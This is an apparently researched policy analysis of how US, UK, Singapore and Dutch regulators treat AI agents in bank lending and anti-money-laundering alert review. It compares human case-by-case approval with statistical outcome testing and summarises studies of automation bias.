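In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on model risk together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervise other banks. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these models are new and changing quickly. It also excludes deterministic rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it doesn't cover most hard limits. At the same time, the agencies withdrew their 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work.

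The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents, but they don't appear to have issued this joint request as of the end of November 2026. The FDIC has issued its own request, which is about IT examinations and mentions agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The agency asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments.

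On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "super intelligence", the term the US government adopted that autumn. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the software is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

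The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the examples for each tier, some of which concern lending and money laundering:

| Tier | Typical use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts with some or full autonomy, has a large impact and is hard to reverse | Real-time credit decisions; releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
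| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; deciding AML alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summarising documents for credit memoranda |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions |

The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. It describes prior approval as mandatory only for the third tier. For the second tier, which includes AML alerts, it mentions only monitoring. The OCC therefore seems to accept a bank letting an agent decide alerts without a person approving each decision, although it treats this as a high-risk use.

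Requiring human approval doesn't by itself make an agent less risky. The OCC's framework warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), reviewers may need enough expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action, and large volumes of approvals can make their oversight less effective. This supports sending reviewers fewer cases, provided that the bank selects the ones that need human review.

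The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under a rule in effect since 2 November 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners can issue a formal criticism, called a matter requiring attention, only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. An examiner would have to show one or the other to issue a formal criticism over an agent that escalates too few cases.

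Examiners have been asking about these controls since before the framework. In June 2026, sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about human oversight, "kill switches" that shut an AI system down, and who has the authority to intervene, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October the FDIC was asking similar questions. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the three agencies also wanted to know what stops agents from exceeding their authority and whether people remain involved in key decisions.

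To answer the question about shutdown, a bank needs to name the person who can stop the agent at any hour, have tested the switch, and have a plan for the cases that pile up while the agent is off. National Law Review lists kill switches, tested fallback processes, and limits on how fast an agent may act among the controls in the OCC framework.

State-chartered banks can also look for guidance to the AI framework that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state regulators, released in September 2026. According to Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), a Mississippi regulator has since discussed the framework with compliance officers from the state's community banks.

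### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had criticised the April guidance for leaving out agentic AI before the OCC issued its framework. In August it told House Democrats that the exclusion let banks govern their riskiest and least understood systems without a rulebook, and it wanted the agencies to reverse it.

The November framework did not satisfy the group. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three objections:

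- The framework doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason.
- It omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for the bank's risks.
- It is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits that banks set.

The framework does consider explanations, so the first objection goes too far if it means otherwise. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) says the method for rating risk considers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. But this is only one factor in an optional rating, and a bank that rates poorly doesn't have to change anything unless it also breaks Regulation B. Better Markets has called for a guaranteed explanation of every unfavourable credit decision made with AI and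 for independent audits of lending models.

The second objection is harder to settle. According to National Law Review, the framework's governance and accountability component considers whether a bank's leadership and board receive appropriate reports. Receiving a report is not the same as being responsible for the result, so the group may still have a point. On the third objection, the framework's opening pages explicitly instruct examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

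Meeting these objections would not require a person to decide every application. An agent could refuse loans on its own and still meet the demands for explanations and audits, so the group's dispute with the OCC is mostly about whether the OCC's expectations should be binding.

### The UK, Singapore and the Netherlands

The UK moved away from the EU's approach with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, lenders have been able to make significant decisions by software alone without needing consent, a contract or a specific law. They must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

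The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, including data about health. If the woman who missed three loan payments while in hospital explains this in her application, and the agent takes it into account, the decision relies partly on health data. The agent could then decide alone only under narrower conditions, such as with her explicit consent. British lenders therefore have a legal reason to require human review of such explanations.

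Singapore's approach is closer to the OCC's. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on AI risk, including risk from agents. Each institution would rate its uses of AI by their impact, their complexity and how much it relies on them, and choose controls to match. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents that recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. Closing an alert could be irreversible if the money is about to leave the country.

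In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled partly in favour of bunq, an app-based bank, in a dispute with the Dutch central bank over bunq's AML checks. The central bank had objected, among other things, that bunq did too little to establish what each new customer wanted the account for. bunq argued that it could understand and monitor its customers by analysing data about them. The tribunal found that the law set the result a bank had to achieve but left it some freedom to choose the method, and that the central bank had not shown that bunq's method fell short on this point.

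bunq lost on other points, including its checks on where politically exposed customers, such as ministers, had got their money. A bank that chooses its own method must therefore still show that it works for customers who pose a higher risk. The case came before language-model agents were in use and didn't decide whether software may close alerts alone. From July 2027, the EU's new regulation will in any case require meaningful human intervention when a bank accepts or rejects a customer.

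### Widening an agent's authority step by step

Before a bank automates routine cases, it has to find out which ones its agent handles well. Under graduated autonomy, the bank gives the agent authority over one low-risk category at a time and extends that authority only when the results justify doing so.

Suppose a bank's monitoring system raises many alerts when customers receive their annual bonus. The bank could proceed as follows:

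1. It defines the category exactly, for example as a payment of up to $20,000 from an employer that has paid the customer for at least a year. It also decides in advance what results the agent must achieve.
2. The agent runs in shadow mode alongside the staff.
3. A senior investigator examines every alert on which the agent and the staff disagree, without knowing which of them gave which answer.
4. If the results are good enough, the agent begins to close alerts in this category alone. Code keeps it within the category, and staff continue to check a random sample.
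5. The bank then tests the agent on another category, or takes the first one back if the results get worse.

Suppose the trial covers 2,000 alerts, and the agent and the staff agree to close 1,900 and investigate 40. Of the other 60, the agent would close 45 that the staff would investigate and investigate 15 that the staff would close. The senior investigator finds 6 suspicious alerts among the 45 and 4 among the 15. The agent would therefore have missed 6 suspicious alerts that the staff caught and caught 4 that the staff missed.

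With such small numbers, the difference of two could easily be due to chance. Under the earlier assumptions of $50 for a review and $5,000 for a missed case, two extra missed cases cost $10,000. The agent would send only 55 alerts to people, which would save 1,945 reviews, or about $97,000, enough to cover about 19 extra missed cases. The bank should still find out why the agent missed the six cases. If they all involved employers that had recently changed owners, the bank could exclude such employers from the category.

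The comparison doesn't reveal suspicious alerts that both the agent and the staff would close. The staff already miss these alerts, so handing the category to the agent wouldn't add to these misses. But a bank that looks only at disagreements could conclude that both are excellent when both miss the same suspicious alerts. The senior investigator should also examine some of the 1,900 alerts that both would close.

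In lending, the comparison takes longer. A lender can see at once whether an agent agrees with its underwriters, but it may not know for a year or more whether the borrowers will repay. If it expects 3% of 1,000 automatically approved loans to default, it should see about 30 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 if the defaults are independent. A total above 41 would therefore be a warning sign. But few borrowers will have had time to default after three months, so a low count at that point is weak evidence about the final total.

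Good results in one category are also weak evidence that the agent will do well in another. An agent that recognises bonuses may still misjudge cryptocurrency transfers. If a software supplier changes the underlying language model, the old results may no longer apply, and the bank should repeat the comparison before it relies on the agent again.

The bank has to update the agent's written authority each time it adds a category. According to Crowell & Moring, examiners using the OCC framework may treat any activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result seems reasonable. Updating the written authority also guards against the gradual drift in The Legal 500's hypothetical bank, where a tool for entering figures ended up shaping risk ratings.

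### Confident mistakes among the routine cases

Critics object that if a bank escalates only doubtful cases, its reviewers never see the agent's most confident mistakes, such as an alert it wrongly closed with 99.9% confidence. Even if the agent does well on the cases that people check, the bank can't infer that it does well on the rest.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, according to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). The article says these models "confidently produced wrong results" on a large scale and without enough independent challenge. Jones Walker cites a more recent case, Bank of America's $1.2 billion penalty for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, to illustrate the risk of relying too much on automated monitoring. It doesn't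 explain what part automation played, and a monitoring system that raises too few alerts would be a different fault from an agent that wrongly closes alerts.

Criminals can make the problem worse. If launderers learn that a bank's agent closes alerts about bonuses, they can set up a company that pays its "employees" a regular wage for a year and then pays them a large bonus. The agent would be confident in closing the alert because the payments had been designed to look routine.

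Supporters reply that a bank has to compare these mistakes with the ones people would make if they reviewed everything. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are suspicious, and ten analysts who each work seven hours. If the analysts review every alert, they have about four minutes for each. If the agent closes 800 without human review, they have 21 minutes for each of the remaining 200. An analyst catches 40% of suspicious cases in four minutes and 90% in 21 minutes, and the agent wrongly closes 2 of the 20 suspicious alerts.

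| Arrangement | Analysts | Suspicious cases caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,000 alerts quickly | 10 | 8 |
| The agent closes 800 and people review 200 properly | 10 | 16.2 |
| People review all 1,000 alerts properly | 50 | 18 |

With ten analysts, the bank catches about twice as many cases if it lets the agent close the routine ones. This remains better as long as the agent wrongly closes no more than 11 of the 20. The critics are right that proper review of everything would catch the most, but the bank would need 40 more analysts to catch 1.8 more cases a day. At $50 each, the 800 extra reviews cost $40,000, so they are worth it only if a missed case costs more than about $22,000.

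The result depends heavily on how much more analysts catch when they have more time. If they caught 80% of suspicious cases in four-minute reviews, ten analysts could review everything and catch 16 suspicious cases, almost as many as with the agent. The bank would then gain little from automation except time.

Supporters also argue that a bank can correct a software error more thoroughly than a human one. If an agent has misread one type of payslip, the bank can search its records for every application with that type of payslip and decide them again. It has no similar way to find the applications an underwriter misjudged when tired. The OCC framework suggests this kind of repair after an AI system goes wrong. According to The Legal 500, banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the work is complete.

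This only helps once the bank has discovered the error, so the bank can't rely only on the agent's confidence to choose which cases people review. Mandatory review categories and random checks also send reviewers some of the cases the agent is sure about. In the bonus example, the bank might require a person to review any alert about a company with few employees and no visible business.

A lender can also let its agent approve clear cases alone and have an underwriter review every proposed refusal. The lender eventually discovers wrongful approvals when borrowers stop paying, but it has no similar way to discover wrongful refusals. This arrangement takes more staff time where most applicants are refused. A bank can't divide its money-laundering alerts in the same way, because closing an alert is the routine decision and wrongly closed alerts are also the mistakes it is least likely to discover.

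## The case for testing outcomes instead of reviewing each case

An agent that decides routine cases alone makes some mistakes that no reviewer sees. A bank could send more cases to people, or it could let the agent's decisions take effect and test large numbers of them afterwards. With the second approach, the bank would still need skilled staff, but they would measure how well the agent decides instead of approving its decisions.

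### Green's argument against human oversight policies

The case for testing outcomes draws on a critique of human review in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

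All these policies assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, but most of the research Green reviews suggests they can't do so reliably. People accept wrong recommendations, and when they overrule the software, they often overrule a correct answer. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score.

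Better conditions for reviewers may not solve the problem. Under the policies on meaningful review, reviewers should have the authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to disagree. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also argues that the task itself is flawed, because an agency adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

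Requiring human review when reviewers can't do the job also makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular because a score is useful only if it can change decisions, and then it has to be good enough to do so. An agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

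Human oversight also moves blame from the people who chose a system to the person who operated it. When a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief did too, even though he has put the system's error rate at 96%.

Green wants an agency to justify each algorithm in writing, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. He accepts that software may decide mostly or entirely alone when a decision needs little individual judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. He adds that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

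### From government to banks

Green wrote about government, though he notes that some of the 41 documents also cover other settings and that much of his analysis applies in those settings. His points about reviewers apply most easily to banks, because an underwriter checking a proposed refusal has much the same task as an official checking a benefits decision. His points about blame also apply, because a bank's managers can fault the analyst who approved 300 closures in a day instead of the executive who set that workload.

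The argument about false security is weaker for bad loans. A lender loses money on every default, so it has a reason to replace a poor model no matter who signs the approvals. But it doesn't see what it loses by wrongly refusing applicants, and a bank seldom learns of laundering it missed. For those two errors, a bank is in much the same position as a government agency, and human sign-off could hide a bad system for years.

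Green asks how much judgement a decision needs, and the answer also varies between cases within one bank. Estimating whether an applicant with a steady salary will repay is close to pure prediction, which he would leave to a good algorithm, but deciding whether a stay in hospital excuses three missed payments takes more judgement.

His remedy is the hardest part to apply to banks. Customers don't vote on a bank's software, and a bank that published how its agent closes alerts would help money launderers, so the board and the supervisors would have to examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

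His evidence also predates language-model agents. Unlike a risk score alone, an agent can point a reviewer to the documents behind its recommendation, but it can also write a persuasive case for a wrong recommendation.

### What financial regulators said in 2026

Some financial regulators share these doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that officials considered human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted financial firms to assign responsibility for the whole process that uses it, as they would have before the technology arrived. One version of the article attributes this view to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. Another names IOSCO, the international association of securities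 regulators, in place of the FSB.

The official documents that followed are more cautious. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade and make payments, not loans or money-laundering alerts. She thought more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed but didn't specify what that would involve. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift in approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

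The FSB has asked for both kinds of control. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (10 June 2026) recommends testing and continuous monitoring of performance, as well as human oversight suited to the risk and autonomy of each use. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of what people can review at scale shaped the draft's advice on oversight. The final version in October put more weight on human approval. It calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The guidance doesn't bind banks, and neither Breeden nor the FSB proposed replacing case review with outcome testing.

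At roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025, several participants said that their usual way of validating a model, by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. If a bank can't follow how its agent reaches decisions, it has to judge the agent by its results.

### What a random sample can prove

The basic test is to draw a random sample of the agent's decisions and have investigators decide them again. Suppose an agent closes 8,000 alerts a month, and investigators re-examine 300 of them without finding a mistake. The bank can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. (After n checks without a mistake, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.) The agent could still be missing as many as 80 suspicious cases a month. If the investigators find one wrongly closed alert among the 300, the upper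 bound rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 125 cases.

| Checks without a mistake | Upper bound on the error rate | Missed cases a month, at most | Cost at $50 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 80 | $15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 | $150,000 |

Whether 1% is good enough depends on what a missed case costs. At $5,000 each, 80 missed cases cost $400,000, the same as reviewing all 8,000 closures at $50 each. A sample of 300 with no mistakes is then just enough to show that reviewing everything would cost at least as much as it saves, even with perfect reviewers. If a missed case costs $50,000, the bank needs a sample of about 3,000 with no mistakes to show the same.

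The bank could spread 3,000 checks over ten months, but the result would mean little if the agent changed during that time. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB warns in its final guidance that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

The calculation also assumes that the investigators recognise every wrongly closed alert. If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles to 2%, or 160 cases a month. Outcome testing therefore still has Green's problem of unreliable reviewers, but it makes the problem more manageable. Two full-time investigators could spend an hour on each of 300 alerts, while doing the same for all 8,000 would take more than 50 investigators. The bank can also mix in old alerts that it has already investigated thoroughly and count how many of the suspicious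 ones its investigators recognise.

### Deciding cases again without seeing the agent's answer

An investigator who knows that the agent closed an alert may look for reasons to agree. In a blind re-review, she sees the transactions and customer records but not the agent's decision, score or summary. The bank mixes in alerts that the agent escalated so that she can't assume it closed every alert she sees. She must also be able to search the bank's records herself, because the agent may have overlooked a relevant one.

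Green mentions a related technique for ordinary case review, in which people make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He cites experiments where this improved the results.

Two investigators sometimes disagree about the same alert, so an investigator's disagreement with the agent doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. The bank can measure how often investigators disagree by giving some alerts to both. If they disagree with each other on 5% of alerts and with the agent on 6%, the agent agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. If they disagree with the agent on 15%, a senior investigator should look for the cause.

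### Testing just below the threshold

Reviewing every closed alert, even perfectly, can't find launderers whose transactions never raised an alert. In the hypothetical bank with 100,000 customers, the monitoring system flagged 80 of the 100 launderers and missed 20. Checking unflagged customers at random would hardly help, because a sample of 300 would have only about a 6% chance of including at least one of the 20.

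The bank can sample transactions just below an alert threshold, where it is more likely to find suspicious activity that its system missed. If the system raises an alert for transfers abroad of more than $50,000, investigators can examine a sample of those between $40,000 and $50,000. If these are suspicious about as often as the larger ones, the threshold is too high.

The same method works for an escalation threshold. Suppose the agent may close alerts it gives less than a 1% chance of being suspicious, and investigators re-examine 200 that it rated between 0.8% and 1%. If its estimates are right, they should find about two suspicious alerts. Finding eight would be strong evidence that the agent underestimates the risk and that the bank should escalate more cases. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the threshold is safe, because this would happen about one time in six even if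 the estimates were right.

The bank can't use this test to find a laundering method that no rule or score picks up, because transactions that use the method aren't near any threshold.

### Comparing errors between groups

A lender has to compare many decisions to see that the agent makes more mistakes with older applicants than with younger ones. An underwriter who reviews one refusal at a time can't see that pattern.

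Suppose investigators re-decide 400 refusals in each of two age groups and find 12 mistakes (3%) among applicants under 50 and 28 (7%) among those aged 50 or over. The difference of 4 percentage points is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same rates but 100 refusals in each group, the difference would be only 1.3 times its standard error, and the lender would need more data. The lender should also compare how often the agent refuses each group, because even a low error rate harms many people in a group that the agent refuses often.

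City AM's *Bank of England* quotes Jem Davis, the central bank's chief compliance officer, as saying that firms probably can't eliminate bias but can actively manage it. She says good governance includes testing with diverse data and monitoring outcomes.

### Loan results arrive late

For approved loans, the lender eventually learns who repaid, which is better evidence than any reviewer's opinion. But a borrower with a four-year loan may make every payment for two years and then default. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 loans a month, and a fault in its agent raises the eventual default rate from 3% to 5%. If the lender notices after nine months, it has already made 9,000 loans under the fault. The fault will cause about 180 extra defaults, costing about $1.1 million if each default loses $6,000.

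Early signs can shorten the delay. If 1% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, the lender expects about 10 in a month's 1,000 loans, and 20 would be a clear warning. This check won't catch an agent that misjudges whether borrowers have secure jobs, because those borrowers run into trouble later.

The lender also has to compare loans of the same age, because newer borrowers have had less time to default. Defaults also rise with unemployment, whether the agent or an underwriter approved the loans. To separate the agent's effect from the economy's, the lender can have underwriters decide a random tenth of applications and compare the two groups of loans as they age.

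### Some results never arrive

Underwriters can reconsider an application the agent refused, but like the agent, they are guessing whether the applicant would repay. The only direct test is to lend to some of the people the agent would refuse.

In the earlier credit example, the lender broke even at a default probability of 11.8%. To test its estimates, it could approve 500 randomly chosen applicants with estimates around 13%, at an expected loss of $84 each, or $42,000 in all. If the estimates are right, about 65 of them will default. If only 40 do, the true rate is closer to 8%, and the lender has been refusing profitable customers. The test would harm the borrowers who default, leaving them with debts they can't repay. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but they are easier to repay, so the results would be a weaker guide to full-sized loans.

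AML monitoring has no equivalent test, because launderers who escape notice don't reveal themselves later. Even when a bank files a suspicious activity report, it usually never learns whether the police found a crime. Most of its records therefore show what its analysts believed, not what customers did. If the bank measures an agent against those records, an agent that copies the analysts' judgments, including their mistakes, will get a perfect score.

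Some evidence arrives by other routes, such as a police request about a customer or a later alert on the same account, and the bank should trace it back to any alert the agent closed. The bank can also run invented laundering schemes through a test copy of its systems and count how many the agent catches, although this tests only methods the bank already knows. For closed alerts, "outcome testing" therefore mostly means comparing the agent with careful investigators, who may miss the same crimes.

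### An executive who can stop the agent

Testing protects customers only if someone acts on the results. Under this approach, the bank names an executive who is accountable for the agent's outcomes and can stop it. This addresses Green's complaint about blame, because responsibility falls on someone who can change the system rather than on an analyst who can only approve or reject its output.

Before seeing any test results, the bank should decide which results would make it suspend the agent. Suppose the executive must suspend the agent when a monthly sample of 300 contains three or more wrongly closed alerts. An agent with a true error rate of 0.25% would trigger the rule by chance in about 4% of months, compared with about 58% at a true rate of 1% and about 94% at 2%. A stricter rule would catch a bad agent sooner but suspend a good one more often. The people who run the tests should not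 report to the executive, who may have promised the board large savings from automation.

Even a well-chosen rule takes effect only after the agent has made errors. An agent with an error rate of 2% would wrongly close about 160 alerts in the month before the first test, and much of the money involved might already be abroad. Outcome testing is therefore safest for decisions the bank can reverse. The bank still needs hard limits and human approval for actions that can't be undone.

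### What statistics can't do for one applicant

The main objection to outcome testing is that it can leave most of an agent's mistakes uncorrected, even if the agent is usually right. Suppose an agent refuses 4,000 applicants a year and 80 of the refusals (2%) are wrong. A sample of 300 refusals would contain about six of the wrong ones. The lender can correct those six, but the other 74 people still have no loan.

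Re-deciding a case from its file can also miss errors caused by incomplete information. An underwriter who re-examines the application of the woman who missed three payments would probably refuse it too, because her stay in hospital isn't in the file, and the lender would then record the original refusal as correct.

Supporters of outcome testing reply that lenders can combine it with a right to appeal. The lender could use some of the time it saves to hear appeals properly, and the woman could explain her illness. The lender would also learn from appeals which facts its files lack. In the EU, banks need appeal procedures anyway, and the law requires a person to take part in some decisions even if nobody appeals.

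Green is sceptical of review after the fact because many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for it, the remedy may come slowly, and the reviewer may judge no better than the software. Testing can address some of these problems, because a lender that discovers a systematic error can reconsider everyone affected without waiting for complaints. An applicant still has to appeal a mistake that affects only her.

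When an agent wrongly closes an alert, the victims of the crime can't appeal because they don't know the alert existed. Case-by-case review protects them only if the reviewer notices what the agent missed. The better method for them is whichever one misses fewer cases with the staff the bank has.

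## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Under any form of human review, the number of cases a bank misses depends partly on how often its reviewers notice the machine's mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a technical paper that summarises research on automation bias, distinguishes two kinds of error. Reviewers make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by signing a refusal that the agent shouldn't have proposed, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. Some reviewers have the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice.

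### Members of the public with a model's predictions

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested how well people use a model's predictions. They recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the loan experiment, 732 people each read short profiles of 40 borrowers and estimated how likely each one was to default. In a parallel experiment, 1,156 people estimated whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. The profiles described real people whose outcomes Green and Chen knew.

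They scored each estimate as

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75. Participants earned a bonus for higher scores.

| What participants saw | Score on loans | Score on defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The profile only | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| The profile and the model's prediction | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| The prediction only after making their own estimate, which they could then change | 0.813 | 0.782 |
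| The prediction, and after each answer the true outcome | 0.779 | 0.751 |
| No participant: the model alone | 0.823 | 0.803 |

Another version filled in the model's prediction as the default answer, and a third explained which facts had influenced the prediction. Neither produced significantly different results from just showing the prediction.

People nearly always did better with the model's help than without it, but the model alone outperformed them in every version. Loan defaults were hard to predict even for the model. Since 26% of the borrowers defaulted, someone who predicted a 30% chance of default for every borrower would have scored about 0.806, slightly more than the participants who were simply shown the model's prediction.

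Participants also couldn't tell when to trust the model. Those who saw more accurate predictions didn't rate the model as more accurate, and confident participants did no better than doubtful ones. Only the participants who received explanations in the loan experiment relied on the model more when its predictions were better. In the experiment about defendants, participants who received the same kind of explanation relied on the model less when its predictions were better.

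The participants had little chance of knowing something the model didn't, because the loan profiles contained only the seven facts the model had used, such as income, credit score and monthly payment. The experiment therefore tests whether untrained people can spot a poor prediction from the model's own inputs. An underwriter who can read bank statements and call the applicant has a better chance of knowing something the model doesn't.

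### Lenders who knew their customers

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 lenders who could have information the model lacked. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, whose model scores each customer and recommends a credit line, the most the customer should owe. Many suppliers limited how far their staff could depart from the recommendation, and some required a senior manager's approval.

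At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended line, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half saw no change.

For the lenders with the slider, the gap between the credit they gave and the credit the model recommended grew 18% more than in the other group. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, so their total lending hardly changed. Over the next two months, the share of their credit on which customers fell behind dropped 13% more than in the other group.

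Almost all of this improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private companies with social media accounts. Payments got worse among customers whom many suppliers wanted. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders accepted more risk with these customers to win their business, and orders did grow 68% more in the group with the slider.

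The result may not hold for a four-year personal loan, because two months is a short time to judge credit and these loans carried no interest. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment compares more human discretion with less and has no group with fully automated decisions. But it shows that experienced people can correct a model when they have information the model lacks.

### Bank staff with a discriminatory model

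The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter out discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. About half did a lending task and the rest did a hiring task.

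The "borrowers" were members of the public who had earlier received a small amount of money, seen it triple and chosen how much to return. Each banker chose between two borrowers 12 times and earned what one of the chosen borrowers had returned. In the hiring task, pay depended on how many sums the chosen candidate had solved. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "generic" model that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which model they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

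The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion.

The discriminatory model still influenced the results. Participants somewhat favoured women when they had no model, but with the generic model they favoured men and discriminated against Italian applicants. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias, as German and Italian participants each preferred applicants of their own nationality. Participants often rejected the advice they were given, but this did not filter out the discrimination, so frequent disagreement may not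 mean that a bank's staff are checking a model's advice carefully.

The task was artificial, and returning money in a game isn't the same as repaying a loan. Participants also couldn't ask applicants for documents. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. Only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in these interviews.

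### Fraud review as a substitute for AML evidence

No published study seems to have measured how often AML investigators catch a language model's mistakes, how often they override it or how long they spend on each case. Several papers describe systems that depend on investigators' review. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents a system in which agents draft suspicious activity reports, another agent checks each draft and an investigator then revises it. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) leaves testing the handover from agent to person for later research. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* argues that a short list of cited evidence reduces investigators' mental effort.

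The closest thing to a result comes from the money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. Its analysts said the written explanations let them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. This suggests the explanations save effort, but it doesn't show whether the analysts noticed when an explanation was wrong. A fluent explanation of a mistaken alert may also look plausible at a glance.

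Fraud review is the closest field to AML monitoring in which human reviewers have been tested, but the two differ in important ways. A fraud analyst decides on a single purchase in about a minute, and the shop usually learns later from the cardholder whether it was fraud. An AML investigation takes longer, and investigators seldom learn whether money was laundered. The tests below also used a predictive score instead of text from a language model.

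In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), three professional analysts reviewed a sample of card payments to a large online shop, half of them fraudulent. When the analysts could see the model's score, they decided about 25% faster than with the payment data alone, but significantly less accurately. They judged 51% of the payments correctly and caught only a quarter of the frauds. The payments had scores close to the shop's decision threshold, so the score was little help in telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

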